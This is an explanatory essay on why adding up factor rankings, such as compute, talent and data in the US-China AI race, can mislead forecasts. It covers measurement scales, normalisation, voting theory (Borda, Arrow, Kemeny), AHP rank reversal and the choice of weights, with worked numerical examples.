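# Forecasting Contests by Adding Up Factor Rankings: When and Why It Misleads

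## What is a factor scorecard, and how does it become a forecast?

A factor scorecard is a table that scores the rivals in a contest on several factors and combines the scores into one total or ranking. A factor can be any input or condition that seems likely to help a rival win, such as steel output in a war, hospital beds in an epidemic, or computer chips in the development of artificial intelligence. Analysts like scorecards because they fit a large comparison on a page. A scorecard describes the rivals, but it becomes a forecast when readers take the top scorer for the likely winner, as they often do.

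At the end of 2025, the Wall Street Journal asked six experts to picture the AI contest between the United States and China as a game of American football and published their half-time scores. One of the six, the newsletter writer Kevin Xu, used a factor scorecard. Xu (2026), in *The AI Competition as a Football Game*, reports that the six worked without seeing each other's scores and that all of them put the United States ahead. Xu divided AI into five layers (energy, infrastructure, chips, foundation models and applications), gave each country points on each layer, and added them up to get 29 for the United States and 25 for China. China led 7 to 3 on energy, so the United States led 26 to 18 on the other four layers combined.

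A four-point half-time lead in a real football game supports a forecast because thousands of finished games show how often such leads hold. There is no similar record of finished AI races.

### From a table to a named winner

The first step is to choose the rivals and the factors, and these choices take judgment. The Wire China's *The Sino-U.S. AI Race* (2026) covered much the same contest with six factors, with the United States leading on at least four. Two of the six, popularity with users and industry revenue, look more like results of doing well in AI than causes of it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, warns against mixing the two. For example, an index of innovation performance should not add research spending to the new products that result from it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*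 (2026) argues that policymakers have fixated on chips, cloud computing and models, which is too short a list. It adds layers such as connected devices, where it rates China "dominant", and compares China with a bloc it calls the G7+ instead of the United States alone.

The next step is scoring. Some scores are measurements, such as gigawatts of electrical capacity, while others are grades or numbers based on an expert's judgment. Xu's energy scores of 3 and 7 match the points for a field goal and a converted touchdown in football, so they may reflect football scoring as much as power generation.

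Gigawatts and researchers do not add, so the analyst has to put the factors on a common scale. This is normalisation, and the OECD handbook lists nine ways of doing it. Ranking is the simplest: first, second, third. It shrugs off extreme values, but it also discards all information about how far apart the rivals are. Min-max normalisation keeps the relative gaps. It gives the worst rival 0 and the best rival 1, and places everyone else by the formula

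(score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

so that raw scores of 10, 55 and 100 become 0, 0.5 and 1. The handbook notes a side effect. If the rivals barely differ on some factor, min-max stretches that sliver of difference across the whole range from 0 to 1.

Then the analyst multiplies each factor by a scoring weight and adds up the results. The handbook calls these weights "essentially value judgements", however they are chosen. It notes that most published indices weight all factors equally, which can hide a lack of evidence for any other choice. Adding scores without stated weights can still count some factors more than others. In Xu's scorecard, the energy layer shared out ten points and all five layers together shared out 54, so at least one other layer counted for more than energy.

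Adding points across factors makes the method compensatory, meaning that strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. In Xu's table, the United States trails by four points on energy and wins back eight on other factors. Whether good applications can really make up for a shortage of electricity depends on how companies build and run AI, but an analyst who adds the columns has already assumed that they can.

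The last step is to treat the contestant with the highest total as the likely winner. The OECD handbook's ten steps for building an index do not include this one. The closest is the ninth, which is to correlate the index with other published measures. The handbook describes composite indicators as a way to start discussion, which is a more modest use than predicting a winner.

### What kind of number is a score?

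Whether it makes sense to add scores depends on what the numbers mean. The standard vocabulary for this comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information. Nominal scales are the lowest level, and their numbers are only labels, like those on football players' shirts.

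An ordinal scale shows only order. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals, which shows that one mineral is harder than another but not by how much. Any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well, so 1, 2, 3 could be replaced with 1, 10, 1000. Every ranking is ordinal, and so are Rhodium Group's verdicts, such as "slight edge" and "dominant".

An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, has equal steps but a zero set by convention. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or a count, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

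Most of the data in an AI scorecard, such as gigawatts and headcounts, is on a ratio scale, meaning that it has a true zero. Ranking those figures puts them on an ordinal scale, which keeps their order but loses the size of the gaps between them. Adding the ranks then treats the gap between first and second as equal to the gap between second and third, and as the same on every factor. One of the national AI indices that Puerta Pereira surveys in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* similarly converts "yes", "partly" and "no" to 1, 0.5 and 0 before adding them up. Statisticians disagree about how strictly to limit such calculations. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that people who rely on Stevens's scale types ignore decades of progress in data analysis.

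### Compute, data and talent

Nearly every AI scorecard includes data, talent and computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, a developer needs all three to train and deploy a leading system. An earlier list, in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has algorithms in place of talent. Scorecards tend to use talent, presumably because researchers are easier to count than ideas.

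Compute is short for computational resources, meaning specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that people also use the word for the number of calculations a processor can perform, or for the hardware alone. Developers run the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of examples, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

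A country's rank on a factor can depend on the measure used. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, of which 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, were in the United States. A white paper from a Chinese government research institute, cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), gives China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. The two sources measure different things, so an analyst could find a respectable figure to rank either country first on compute.

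Data means the examples a model learns from, such as text, images, sound and computer code. Raw quantity is a poor measure of its value, because developers filter heavily. For GPT-3, an early large language model, OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and cut them to about 540 gigabytes, according to CSET. The filtering takes labour. Developers also increasingly use synthetic data, which algorithms generate. So a rival's data score partly reflects its people and machines, which the scorecard already counts in the other two columns.

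Talent means the people who do the research and engineering, and it can be measured as a stock or a flow. Fortune (2026), reporting on a Stanford study, says the United States has the most AI researchers and developers of any country "by far", but the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. The United States therefore looks stronger on the stock than on the flow. The comparison can also depend on whether researchers are counted by where they come from or where they work. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an analysis of authors at a leading AI conference, which found that China produces far more top researchers than the United States but that many of them then work in the United States.

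### What a forecast needs

A forecast needs a defined outcome, a date and a probability, and a ranking has none of these, even if the scores are sound and the total is right.

The outcome is the hardest part to supply for AI, so a scorecard can rank a country first while its readers each have a different outcome in mind. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) contrasts the AI race with the races to build an atomic bomb before Hitler and to put a man on the Moon, where everyone knew what finishing meant. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that people have several finishing lines in mind, including spreading AI through the economy, building robots, and creating an artificial general intelligence comparable to a human's. Caixin Global's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025) doubts that there is a single track, with the United States strong in core technology and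 China in the speed of building and mass adoption.

Forecasters can check whether a question is precise enough with the clairvoyance test, which the public forecasting platform Metaculus attributes to the psychologist Philip Tetlock in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitely whether the event happened. Metaculus gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that has difficulty passing. It suggests breaking the theme into testable questions, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies by size before 2050. "Who will win the AI race?" has the same problem and would need to be broken down in the same way.

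The date matters because without one a forecaster never has to concede. In Commoncog's example, the forecast "Tesla will go bankrupt" can't be proven wrong while Tesla stays solvent, because it may still go bankrupt later, but "Tesla will go bankrupt by 31 December 2020" could be checked on 1 January 2021.

Words are a poor substitute for probabilities. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* recounts how the CIA analyst Sherman Kent discovered that an official had read "a serious possibility" of an invasion as much less likely than the 65% or so Kent had in mind. When Kent asked the colleagues who had worked on the same estimate what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A scorecard is at least as ambiguous, because a 29 to 25 lead doesn't show whether the chance of winning is 55% or 95%. Dividing 29 by the 54 total points doesn't produce a probability either,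 though the result looks like one.

Forecasting tournaments usually grade forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, with lower scores better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, explains that the rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, since inflating or deflating a probability makes the forecast less accurate. A single result proves little, because a forecaster whose 75% calls never failed would be giving numbers that were too low. For example, a prediction market once gave 75% to the US Supreme Court striking down Barack Obama's health-care law, and the court upheld it.

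### Three bodies of research

Three literatures bear on scorecards, and they grew up largely apart.

Multi-criteria decision analysis helps people choose between options that differ on several criteria, such as possible sites for an airport. Its weights reflect how much the chooser cares about each criterion, not how much each factor contributes to winning.

Composite indices are published scorecards that combine many indicators into one number per country or organisation. The OECD handbook cites a 2006 review that counted more than 160 of them. Research on them mostly covers how to build them transparently and how much a country's rank changes when the builder makes different choices.

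In the 1950s, psychologists began comparing simple arithmetic rules with the judgements of experts such as clinicians. This research comes closest to testing whether adding up factors can predict anything, because it checks both the rules and the experts against what happened.

### Four rivals and three factors

In an invented contest, four rivals, A to D, compete to build the best AI system. Talent is the number of researchers, and compute and data are amounts in arbitrary units, so all three columns are on ratio scales. The analyst ranks the rivals on each factor and adds the ranks with equal weights. First place counts as 1, so the rival with the lowest sum is the predicted winner.

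| Rival | Compute | Talent | Data | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (1st) | 500 (1st) | 100 (4th) | 6 |
| B | 20 (2nd) | 480 (2nd) | 110 (1st) | 5 |
| C | 15 (3rd) | 300 (3rd) | 105 (2nd) | 8 |
| D | 10 (4th) | 100 (4th) | 102 (3rd) | 11 |

The order of B, C and D is safe because B beats C on every factor and C beats D on every factor. Decision analysts call this dominance. Any method in which doing better on a factor never hurts will keep that order, so only A's place is in question.

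The rank sum puts A second, behind B. A has five times B's compute, which gains it one place on B. But it has about 9% less data, which loses it three places because C and D fall in the narrow gap between them. An analyst who reads the total as a forecast will therefore pick B, even though A also has 20 more researchers.

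## Can ranks be averaged?

The rank sum put B ahead of A by adding B's second places on compute and talent to its first place on data, as if ranks were quantities. Many scorecards use grades instead of ranks, and the problem with adding is easier to see with grades.

Suppose an analyst grades two rivals, X and Y, on three factors from 1 (very weak) to 5 (world-leading). X gets 5, 2 and 2, for a total of 9. Y gets 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 10, so Y leads. A second analyst, who thinks world leaders are far ahead of everyone else, codes the top grade as 10 instead of 5. The two analysts agree on every grade and on the order of the grades, but X now leads by 14 to 10. Averages have the same problem, since each is the total divided by three.

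The grades can't show which analyst is right, because they are ordinal. Stevens considered a statistic permissible for a scale only if it stays valid under every legitimate recoding of that scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate for length, so a conclusion should not depend on which one the researcher used. The median and percentiles are permissible for an ordinal scale, because the middle item stays in the middle under any renumbering that preserves the order. Means and standard deviations are not, and need at least an interval scale. Stevens pointed out that even the rank-order correlation, which statisticians usually consider safe for ordinal data, assumes equal steps between ranks.

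### Independent scales leave room for one factor

Perhaps some formula cleverer than addition would survive recoding. Mathematicians have worked out exactly which formulas do, and the answer is discouraging.

Give each rival a score on each of several factors, where a score can be any number in some interval, and let a formula F turn those scores into one total. The scales are independent, so an analyst may recode each factor by its own order-preserving rule. Now require that comparisons survive. If one rival's total is higher than another's before the recoding, it must still be higher afterwards, and if two rivals tie, they must still tie. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, state which continuous formulas pass (continuous means that a tiny change in a score never makes the total jump). They are the formulas of the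 form

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = g(xₖ)

where xₖ is the score on one single factor and g is a continuous function that always rises, always falls or is constant. They credit the proof to Kim in 1990 and the groundwork to Osborne in 1970. If the interval has no endpoints, the result holds even without continuity, except that g itself may then jump. If the interval includes an endpoint, a few discontinuous formulas that treat the endpoint specially also pass.

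If a total ranks contestants the same way under every recoding, it either reflects only one factor's score or is the same for everyone. A formula that treats two or more factors alike can't depend on just one, so to meet this condition it must rate all contestants as tied.

Consider two factors, compute and talent, and a formula in which doing better never hurts and only the order on each factor matters. Suppose P has more compute, Q has more talent, and the formula puts P ahead. Now take any other two rivals, one with more compute and the other with more talent. An analyst can turn P's and Q's scores into theirs by stretching each factor's scale separately, which keeps the order on both factors. The formula must therefore favour the rival with more compute again, so any extra compute, however small, beats any lead in talent. If the formula is continuous, talent can't even break ties, because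 a rival with more talent loses when it has slightly less compute and so can't be ahead when compute is equal.

Compute and researchers are counts on ratio scales, so they need not be treated as ordinal. This loosens the restriction, since only the unit of a ratio scale is arbitrary. But Marichal and Mesiar note that if the total is to be on a ratio scale too, the continuous formulas that remain valid when units change multiply the factors together, each raised to some power, which rules out adding. The counts also may not measure usefulness, which is what the forecaster cares about, because 500 researchers may not be five times as useful as 100. Munda (2011), in *Choosing Aggregation Rules for Composite Indicators*, says that anyone who wants to add factors must first convert each one to at least an interval scale. For a forecast, that means an interval scale of contribution to winning,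 which few scorecards attempt.

### What a shared scale allows

The restriction is also looser if all factors share one scale. For example, one panel could grade compute, talent and data against the same standard, so that a 4 means the same for each factor. An analyst who recoded the grades would then have to recode them the same way for every factor.

Averaging ranks fails because recoding the scores can change which rival leads, even when the scores stay in the same order. Marichal and Mesiar compare a rival with scores of 3 and 5, who averages 4, with a rival with scores of 1 and 8, who averages 4.5. If 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7, while 1 and 8 stay the same, the averages become 5.5 and 4.5, which reverses their order.

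Comparisons of medians do survive recoding, as do comparisons at any other fixed position in the sorted list of scores, such as the lowest or the highest. Y's median grade is 3 and X's is 2, so Y leads on the median whether the top grade counts as 5 or 10. Y also has the better worst grade, but X has the better best grade, so the analyst still has to decide whether one outstanding strength or the worst weakness matters more in the contest. The median also ignores some of the information in the grades, since 3, 3 and 1 have the same median as 3, 3 and 5.

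Ranks don't form a shared scale in this sense. B is second on both compute and talent, but has 20% of A's compute and 96% of A's researchers.

### Factors as voters

Ranks seem to get around the one-factor theorem. If an analyst recodes every rival's compute in any order-preserving way, A is still first, B is still second, and the rank sum doesn't change. The theorem doesn't apply because it covers only formulas that score each rival from its own figures, and a rank depends on who else is in the table. This dependence causes other problems, which are familiar from the study of elections.

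Adding ranks is a voting method known as the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With four candidates, a voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none. Here, each factor's ranking of the rivals serves as a ballot. The compute and talent ballots are both A, B, C, D, and the data ballot is B, C, D, A. B gets 7 points and A gets 6, so B finishes ahead of A, just as it does when the ranks are added.

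The points are as arbitrary as the codes for grades. If first place earned 5 points, second 2, third 1 and fourth none, A would beat B by 10 to 9. A wins whenever the gap in points between first and second place is bigger than the gap between second and fourth. Sports leagues can choose these gaps by agreement because the points define who the champion is. A forecaster can't do this, because the forecaster's points don't affect who wins the contest.

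The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous result about voting methods in general, and Arrow and Hervé Raynaud argued in a 1986 book that it carries over to tables of ordinal scores, since such a table is mathematically the same thing as a pile of ballots. Suppose there are at least three rivals, and a method has to turn any possible set of factor rankings into one overall ranking. Two further conditions look harmless:

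- Unanimity: if every factor puts P above Q, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of P and Q depends only on how the factors rank P against Q, and not on where they place anyone else.

Arrow's theorem is that the only methods meeting all these conditions copy the ranking of one factor and ignore the rest. Arrow stated it for voters, and called the voter whose ranking is copied a dictator. The theorem reaches much the same conclusion as the one-factor theorem from different assumptions. But with only two rivals, counting which one leads on more factors meets every condition.

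The rank sum satisfies unanimity but violates independence, as the four-rival example shows. If D drops out, A moves up from fourth to third on data, so its sum falls from 6 to 5 and it ties with B. If C drops out as well, A moves up to second on data and its sum of 4 beats B's 5, because lower is better, even though nothing about A or B has changed.

Munda reproduces a more drastic case from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. Seven indicators rank four options, and the Borda scores are 13 for *a*, 12 for *b*, 11 for *c* and 6 for *d*. Every indicator ranks *d* below *a*. But removing *d* changes the scores to 6 for *a*, 7 for *b* and 8 for *c*, which reverses the order of the remaining three.

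A third party can change who wins a real contest, for instance by buying up scarce chips or allying with one of the leaders. The rank sum doesn't model these actions. D's effect on A and B depends only on where its figures fall in the table, and would be the same if D had no contact with either of them.

### Min-max scaling depends on the weakest rival

A natural remedy is to use the actual figures instead of ranks, as in min-max normalisation. With all four rivals in the table, A scores 1 on compute, 1 on talent and 0 on data, for a total of 2.00. B scores 0.11, 0.95 and 1, for a total of 2.06, so it still leads narrowly.

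Now change one figure that belongs to neither of them. If D had 80 units of data instead of 102, A would no longer be last on data. Its data score would rise from 0 to 0.67, and it would lead B by 2.67 to 2.06. Removing rivals also changes the result, much as it does for ranks:

| Rivals in the table | Rank sum, A and B (lower is better) | Min-max total, A and B (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
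| A, B, C, D | 6 and 5: B leads | 2.00 and 2.06: B leads |
| A, B, C | 5 and 5: tie | 2.00 and 1.96: A leads |
| A, B | 4 and 5: A leads | 2.00 and 1.00: A leads |

The formula divides each factor by its range, the distance from the worst rival to the best, so the worst rival affects how much each factor counts relative to the others. The ranges in the full table are 90 units of compute, 400 researchers and 10 units of data, so one unit of data is worth as much as 9 units of compute or 40 researchers. If D's data falls to 80, the data range triples, and a unit of data is worth only 3 units of compute or about 13 researchers, even though D's loss of data is no evidence that data is less useful.

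Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, showed that normalisation does not remove such scale effects, because the trade-offs between factors in any weighted sum depend on the range of the scores. In their example, a sustainability index lets a country offset the loss of protected species by raising its GDP. The rate of this trade-off changes when the analyst switches from total GDP to GDP per head, even after normalisation, unless the analyst changes the weights to compensate.

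### The dispute over the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Decision analysts have argued about this kind of instability, which they call rank reversal, for more than forty years. The argument has centred on the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a popular method that Thomas Saaty of the University of Pittsburgh developed for choosing between options. The user compares the options two at a time on each criterion and says how many times better one is than the other. The method turns these comparisons into shares that add up to 1 on each criterion, multiplies each share by the criterion's weight, and adds up each option's results.

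Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of the preferred option could reverse the order of the existing options. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, showed that the added option doesn't have to be a copy. In a version with the options relabelled, P and Q are scored on two equally important criteria. Q is three times as good as P on one criterion and a third as good on the other, so they tie. A third option, R, is then added. It is worse than Q on Q's strong criterion and equal to Q on the other, so nobody would choose it over Q. But R takes a third of the shares on the criterion where Q is strong and only a fifth on the criterion where P is strong. The final scores are 23/60 for P, 21/60 for Q and 16/60 for R, so adding R puts P ahead of Q.

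Saaty's side replied that reversals can be reasonable. *The legitimacy of rank reversal* (Saaty and Vargas, 1984) also gave an example in which Belton and Gear's own repair of the method reversed ranks, according to *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified* (Kazibudzki, 2022). *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) gives a favourite illustration. A woman in a small town slightly prefers one hat to another, but when the clerk finds a second copy of the hat she prefers, she sensibly buys the other one because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

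Schoner answered that if scarcity matters to the buyer, it should be one of the criteria. In his counterexample, someone who rates tennis above golf discovers hiking and gives it the same ratings as tennis. The AHP may then rank golf first, although this person prefers both tennis and hiking to golf.

Schoner also suggested a test for whether a reversal is justified. If the newcomer brings information that justifies the new order, that order remains after the newcomer leaves. In one of his examples, from a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders steak because even a bad cook can manage it. The diner switches to salmon on hearing that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, which suggests a capable chef. If the frogs' legs run out, the diner will still want salmon. Similarly, in a forecast, if a rival with little compute built a leading system, that would be a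 reason to value compute less for everyone, and the reason would still hold after that rival left. D's rank in the data column provides no such evidence, and its effect on the order disappears when D is removed.

The hat story is also about what a buyer wants, and a buyer may reasonably want a hat less because someone else could own one like it. But a forecast is about what will happen, and C having 105 units of data doesn't make A less likely to beat B.

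Saaty and colleagues offer a remedy called the ideal mode, which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. Millet and Saaty's *On the relativity of relative measures* describes the AHP as supporting two procedures, one that preserves rank and one that does not, and gives guidelines for choosing between them. In the four-rival example, dividing by the best gives A 2.91 and B 2.16, and C and D don't affect these totals because neither is best on any criterion. A new rival that is best on a criterion can still change the order. If one arrived with 10,000 units of compute, A's lead over B on compute would shrink to almost nothing, and B would move ahead of A by 1.96 to 1.92. Saaty and colleagues avoid this by continuing to divide by the best scores among the first options, which lets later options score above 1. A then stays ahead of B if the new rival is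 added later, but not if it was included from the start.

Another remedy is to multiply instead of adding. Barzilai and Golany, in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, found that this avoids rank reversal, provided that the analyst works with ratios between options instead of normalised scores. A's three figures multiply to 5,000,000 and B's to 1,056,000, and the ratio between these products doesn't depend on C, D or the units. Saaty and colleagues reject multiplication because a low score on a minor criterion can come out above a high score on a major one once each is raised to the power of its weight. For example, 0.2 to the power 0.1 is 0.85, while 0.8 to the power 0.9 is 0.82. This objection seems weak, because the method compares rivals on the same criterion and doesn't require comparing those two numbers. Avoiding rank reversal doesn't guarantee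 that multiplying is a good model of a particular contest.

Kazibudzki defends the AHP differently. He concludes that examples of reversal built on exact scores should not count, because people's comparisons are imprecise and the scores are therefore only estimates. But Schoner assumed perfectly consistent comparisons so that error could not explain the result. Imprecise judgements are an additional problem and do not fix the arithmetic.

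The AHP is also sensitive to codes, like the grades of X and Y. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, examined a NASA manual in which astronauts compared 20 possible features of Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit. For each pair, the astronauts said only which feature was more important, or that the two were equal. For the AHP, NASA coded "more important" as 2, a tie as 1 and "less important" as 0.5. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and tried other codes for "more important". With 2, trash removal ranked third and a room table fourth. Their order reversed somewhere between 3 and 4, and was still reversed at 6. The scores were close (0.163 against 0.162 with NASA's code), so the swap mattered little in practice. But the ranking depended on whether "more important" meant twice or six times as important, and the astronauts had never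 expressed a view on that.

### Counting pairwise wins

Munda and Nardo prefer a method that never uses the size of a lead. They recommend it for indices whose weights are meant to express importance, and it traces back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary and critic of Borda. Munda sets out a general version, which the mathematician John Kemeny described in 1959:

1. For each pair of rivals, add up the weights of the factors on which the first beats the second.
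2. For each possible ranking of all the rivals, add up the support for every pair in the order that the ranking puts them.
3. Choose the ranking with the most support.

In the example, with equal weights, A beats each of the others on two of the three factors, and B beats C and D on all three. The ranking A, B, C, D has a support of 15, compared with 14 if A and B are swapped and 12 for the ranking on the data ballot (B, C, D, A). So this method picks A, and A's lead over B doesn't depend on C or D.

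The method uses only order, so it accepts ordinal data without arbitrary codes. It is also non-compensatory, since no lead on one factor, however big, can make up for a loss on another. But, as Munda and Nardo acknowledge, it may discard information about intensity. A would still win with 21 units of compute instead of 100, or if it had no data at all. A's lead of 20 researchers counts as much as its fivefold lead in compute. If B hired 30 more researchers, it would have 510 to A's 500 and lead on two of the three factors, so the forecast would switch to B.

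Munda suggests treating differences below a threshold as ties. With a 5% threshold, A and B would tie on talent. A would then lead on compute and B on data, so they would be level overall.

Pairwise counting can also produce a cycle. If compute ranks three rivals P, Q, R, talent ranks them Q, R, P and data ranks them R, P, Q, then P beats Q on two factors, Q beats R on two and R beats P on two. Kemeny's method can break many such cycles by choosing the ranking with the most support, but here three rankings tie. Munda reports that cycles become extremely common with many rivals and many indicators. Arrow's theorem implies that Kemeny's method can't fully satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives either, but Munda notes that it is less prone to rank reversal than the Borda count.

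### When averaging works anyway

Statisticians often average ordinal data, and Stevens conceded that the practice often leads to "fruitful results." He wrote that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose, but that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

An analyst can therefore ask how unequal the steps would have to be to overturn a result. X overtakes Y only if the code for the top grade is more than 6, which means the step from 4 to 5 must be more than twice as big as each of the others. If that seems far-fetched, Y's lead is reasonably safe. The four-rival table does worse on this check, because no single spacing of the ranks comes close to fitting both columns. On compute, first place leads second by 80 units and second leads fourth by 10. On talent, the same gaps are 20 and 380 researchers.

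Replacing figures with ranks loses little information when there are few extreme values. If two measures are jointly normal, for example, the correlation between their ranks differs from the ordinary correlation by less than 0.02. But that result is for large populations, and contests often have only a handful of rivals, one of which may be far ahead of the rest on an important factor.

The Borda count also has theoretical support, based on Condorcet's model of voting. Condorcet assumed that one candidate is the best and that voters are imperfect judges of which one. Each voter compares any two candidates correctly with the same probability, above one half, and each judgement is independent of that voter's other judgements and of other voters' judgements. Munda follows Peyton Young's reading of Condorcet. Young showed in 1988 that under these assumptions Kemeny's method picks the ranking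 most likely to be right. He also showed that if each judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss, the candidate with the highest Borda score is the most likely to be the best. So adding up ranks can be a good way to find a winner when many weak, independent judgements bear on the same question.

Averaging ranks helps when the factors are noisy signals of one underlying strength, such as three polls of the same electorate or three judges scoring the same dive, because their errors partly cancel. If each of three independent signals picks the better of two rivals 60% of the time, a majority of them picks the better one about 65% of the time. With nine signals, the figure is about 73%. If the signals all share the same error, three of them are no better than one.

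Compute, talent and data are separate inputs that a developer combines to build a system, not three measurements of one hidden quantity. A's fourth place on data reflects how much data A has, so its two first places can't correct it as they might correct an unlucky measurement of A's general strength. How much the shortage matters depends on how the inputs work together.

An analyst can tell the two situations apart by asking whether a perfect measurement of one column would make the others unnecessary. A perfect poll would make every other poll of that electorate unnecessary, but a forecaster who knew A's compute exactly would still need to know about its researchers and data.

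Some factors are both inputs and signals. Researchers are an input, but if they tend to join the developer they expect to succeed, their choices also signal what insiders believe. An analyst can also have several signals of a single input. Three independent estimates of a country's computing capacity are worth averaging to get a better compute column, but that is no reason to average the compute column with the talent column.

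## Who sets the weights, and how much do they decide?

Compute, talent and data are separate inputs, so a forecaster who adds them up has to decide how much each one counts. The rank sum counted them equally, which put B ahead of A, but some other weights would put A ahead. Choosing weights is harder than it looks because analysts use "weight" to mean two different things.

### Preference weights and predictive coefficients

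Decision analysis uses preference weights, which reflect what the chooser cares about. One family choosing a house may give the garden a weight of 60% and another may give it 10%, and neither is making a mistake.

A forecast needs predictive coefficients, which measure how much each factor changes the expected result. In the simplest case they are the b's in

expected result = a + b₁ × compute + b₂ × talent + b₃ × data

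and a forecaster estimates them from past contests. Unlike a preference weight, a predictive coefficient can be wrong. It can also be close to zero for a factor that everyone considers vital. No racing car can win without fuel, but if every team brings enough of it, fuel doesn't help to predict the winner.

A forecast that uses preference weights as coefficients partly reflects the values of whoever set them. In Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a panel of experts weights eight categories, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The categories include research, the economy and infrastructure, but also diversity, responsible AI and public opinion. An expert who wants a country's AI sector to be diverse could reasonably give diversity a high weight, but that weight is not evidence that diverse sectors build better systems.

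The OECD handbook describes a common way of collecting experts' weights, in which each expert divides 100 points among the indicators. It cautions that the points may reflect urgency instead of importance. For example, experts may give ozone emissions more points because they think governments have done too little about them.

In a weighted sum, weights act as exchange rates between factors. Munda and Nardo show that if a rival loses one unit on factor *j*, it needs wⱼ ÷ wᵣ more units on factor *r* to keep the same total, where wⱼ and wᵣ are the factors' weights. They accept only one way of setting such weights. An interviewer shows someone two options that differ on only two factors, then adjusts one score until the person has no preference between them. Each comparison gives one equation, so N − 1 comparisons are enough to work out the weights of N factors. Munda and Nardo suspect that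 analysts usually rate importance instead because it is much easier.

A forecaster would have to ask how much extra compute would keep a contestant's chance of winning the same if it lost 100 researchers. People can't answer that from their own preferences.

The two meanings also affect how to read research on weighting. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, a 1998 simulation study, found that equal weights did much worse than weights based on what people had stated, even when those statements contained large random errors. But it judged each method by how well it served the decision-maker's true preferences. Equal weights have a much better record in studies that check predictions against real outcomes.

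### Which weights pick A?

Suppose the three weights add up to 1, and call data's weight *w*. A is first on compute and talent and fourth on data, so its weighted rank sum is (1 − *w*) + 4*w*, or 1 + 3*w*. B is second on compute and talent and first on data, so its sum is 2 − *w*. The lower sum wins, so A beats B only when *w* is below 1/4. With equal weights, *w* is 1/3, so B wins. The split between compute and talent doesn't matter, because A is first and B is second on both.

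An analyst can use stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) to find what share of all possible weightings favours each rival. If nobody has stated a preference, SMAA treats all weightings as equally likely. *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) describes how to generate the weights, which amounts to cutting a line of length 1 at random points and using the lengths of the pieces. Three factors need two cuts. If the last piece is the weight on data, it is above 1/4 only when both cuts fall in the first three quarters of the line, which has a probability of (3/4)², or 9/16. So B wins on 9/16 of all weightings and A wins on 7/16.

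These shares are not probabilities of winning the contest, and they depend on how the analyst scaled the factors. With min-max scores instead of ranks, A wins under almost exactly half of all weightings. If the analyst divides each figure by the best one on that factor, A wins under 93%. A's small shortfall in data lowers its score by a full point under min-max scaling but by only 0.09 under the second method.

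An analyst who can't put numbers on the weights may still be able to rank the factors by importance. Rank-order centroid weights turn such a ranking into numbers. With K factors, the factor in position *i* gets

(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/K) ÷ K

which for three factors gives 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, explains that this is the average of all the weightings that agree with the ranking. In the example, the result depends on where the analyst places data:

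| Data's place among the factors | Weight on data | A's sum | B's sum | Leader (lower sum) | Share of matching weightings on which A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.611 | 2.83 | 1.39 | B | None |
| Second | 0.278 | 1.83 | 1.72 | B | 3/8 |
| Last | 0.111 | 1.33 | 1.89 | A | 15/16 |

A wins only if the analyst places data last. When data is second, B's lead is narrow, and A would win under more than a third of the weightings that fit the ranking.

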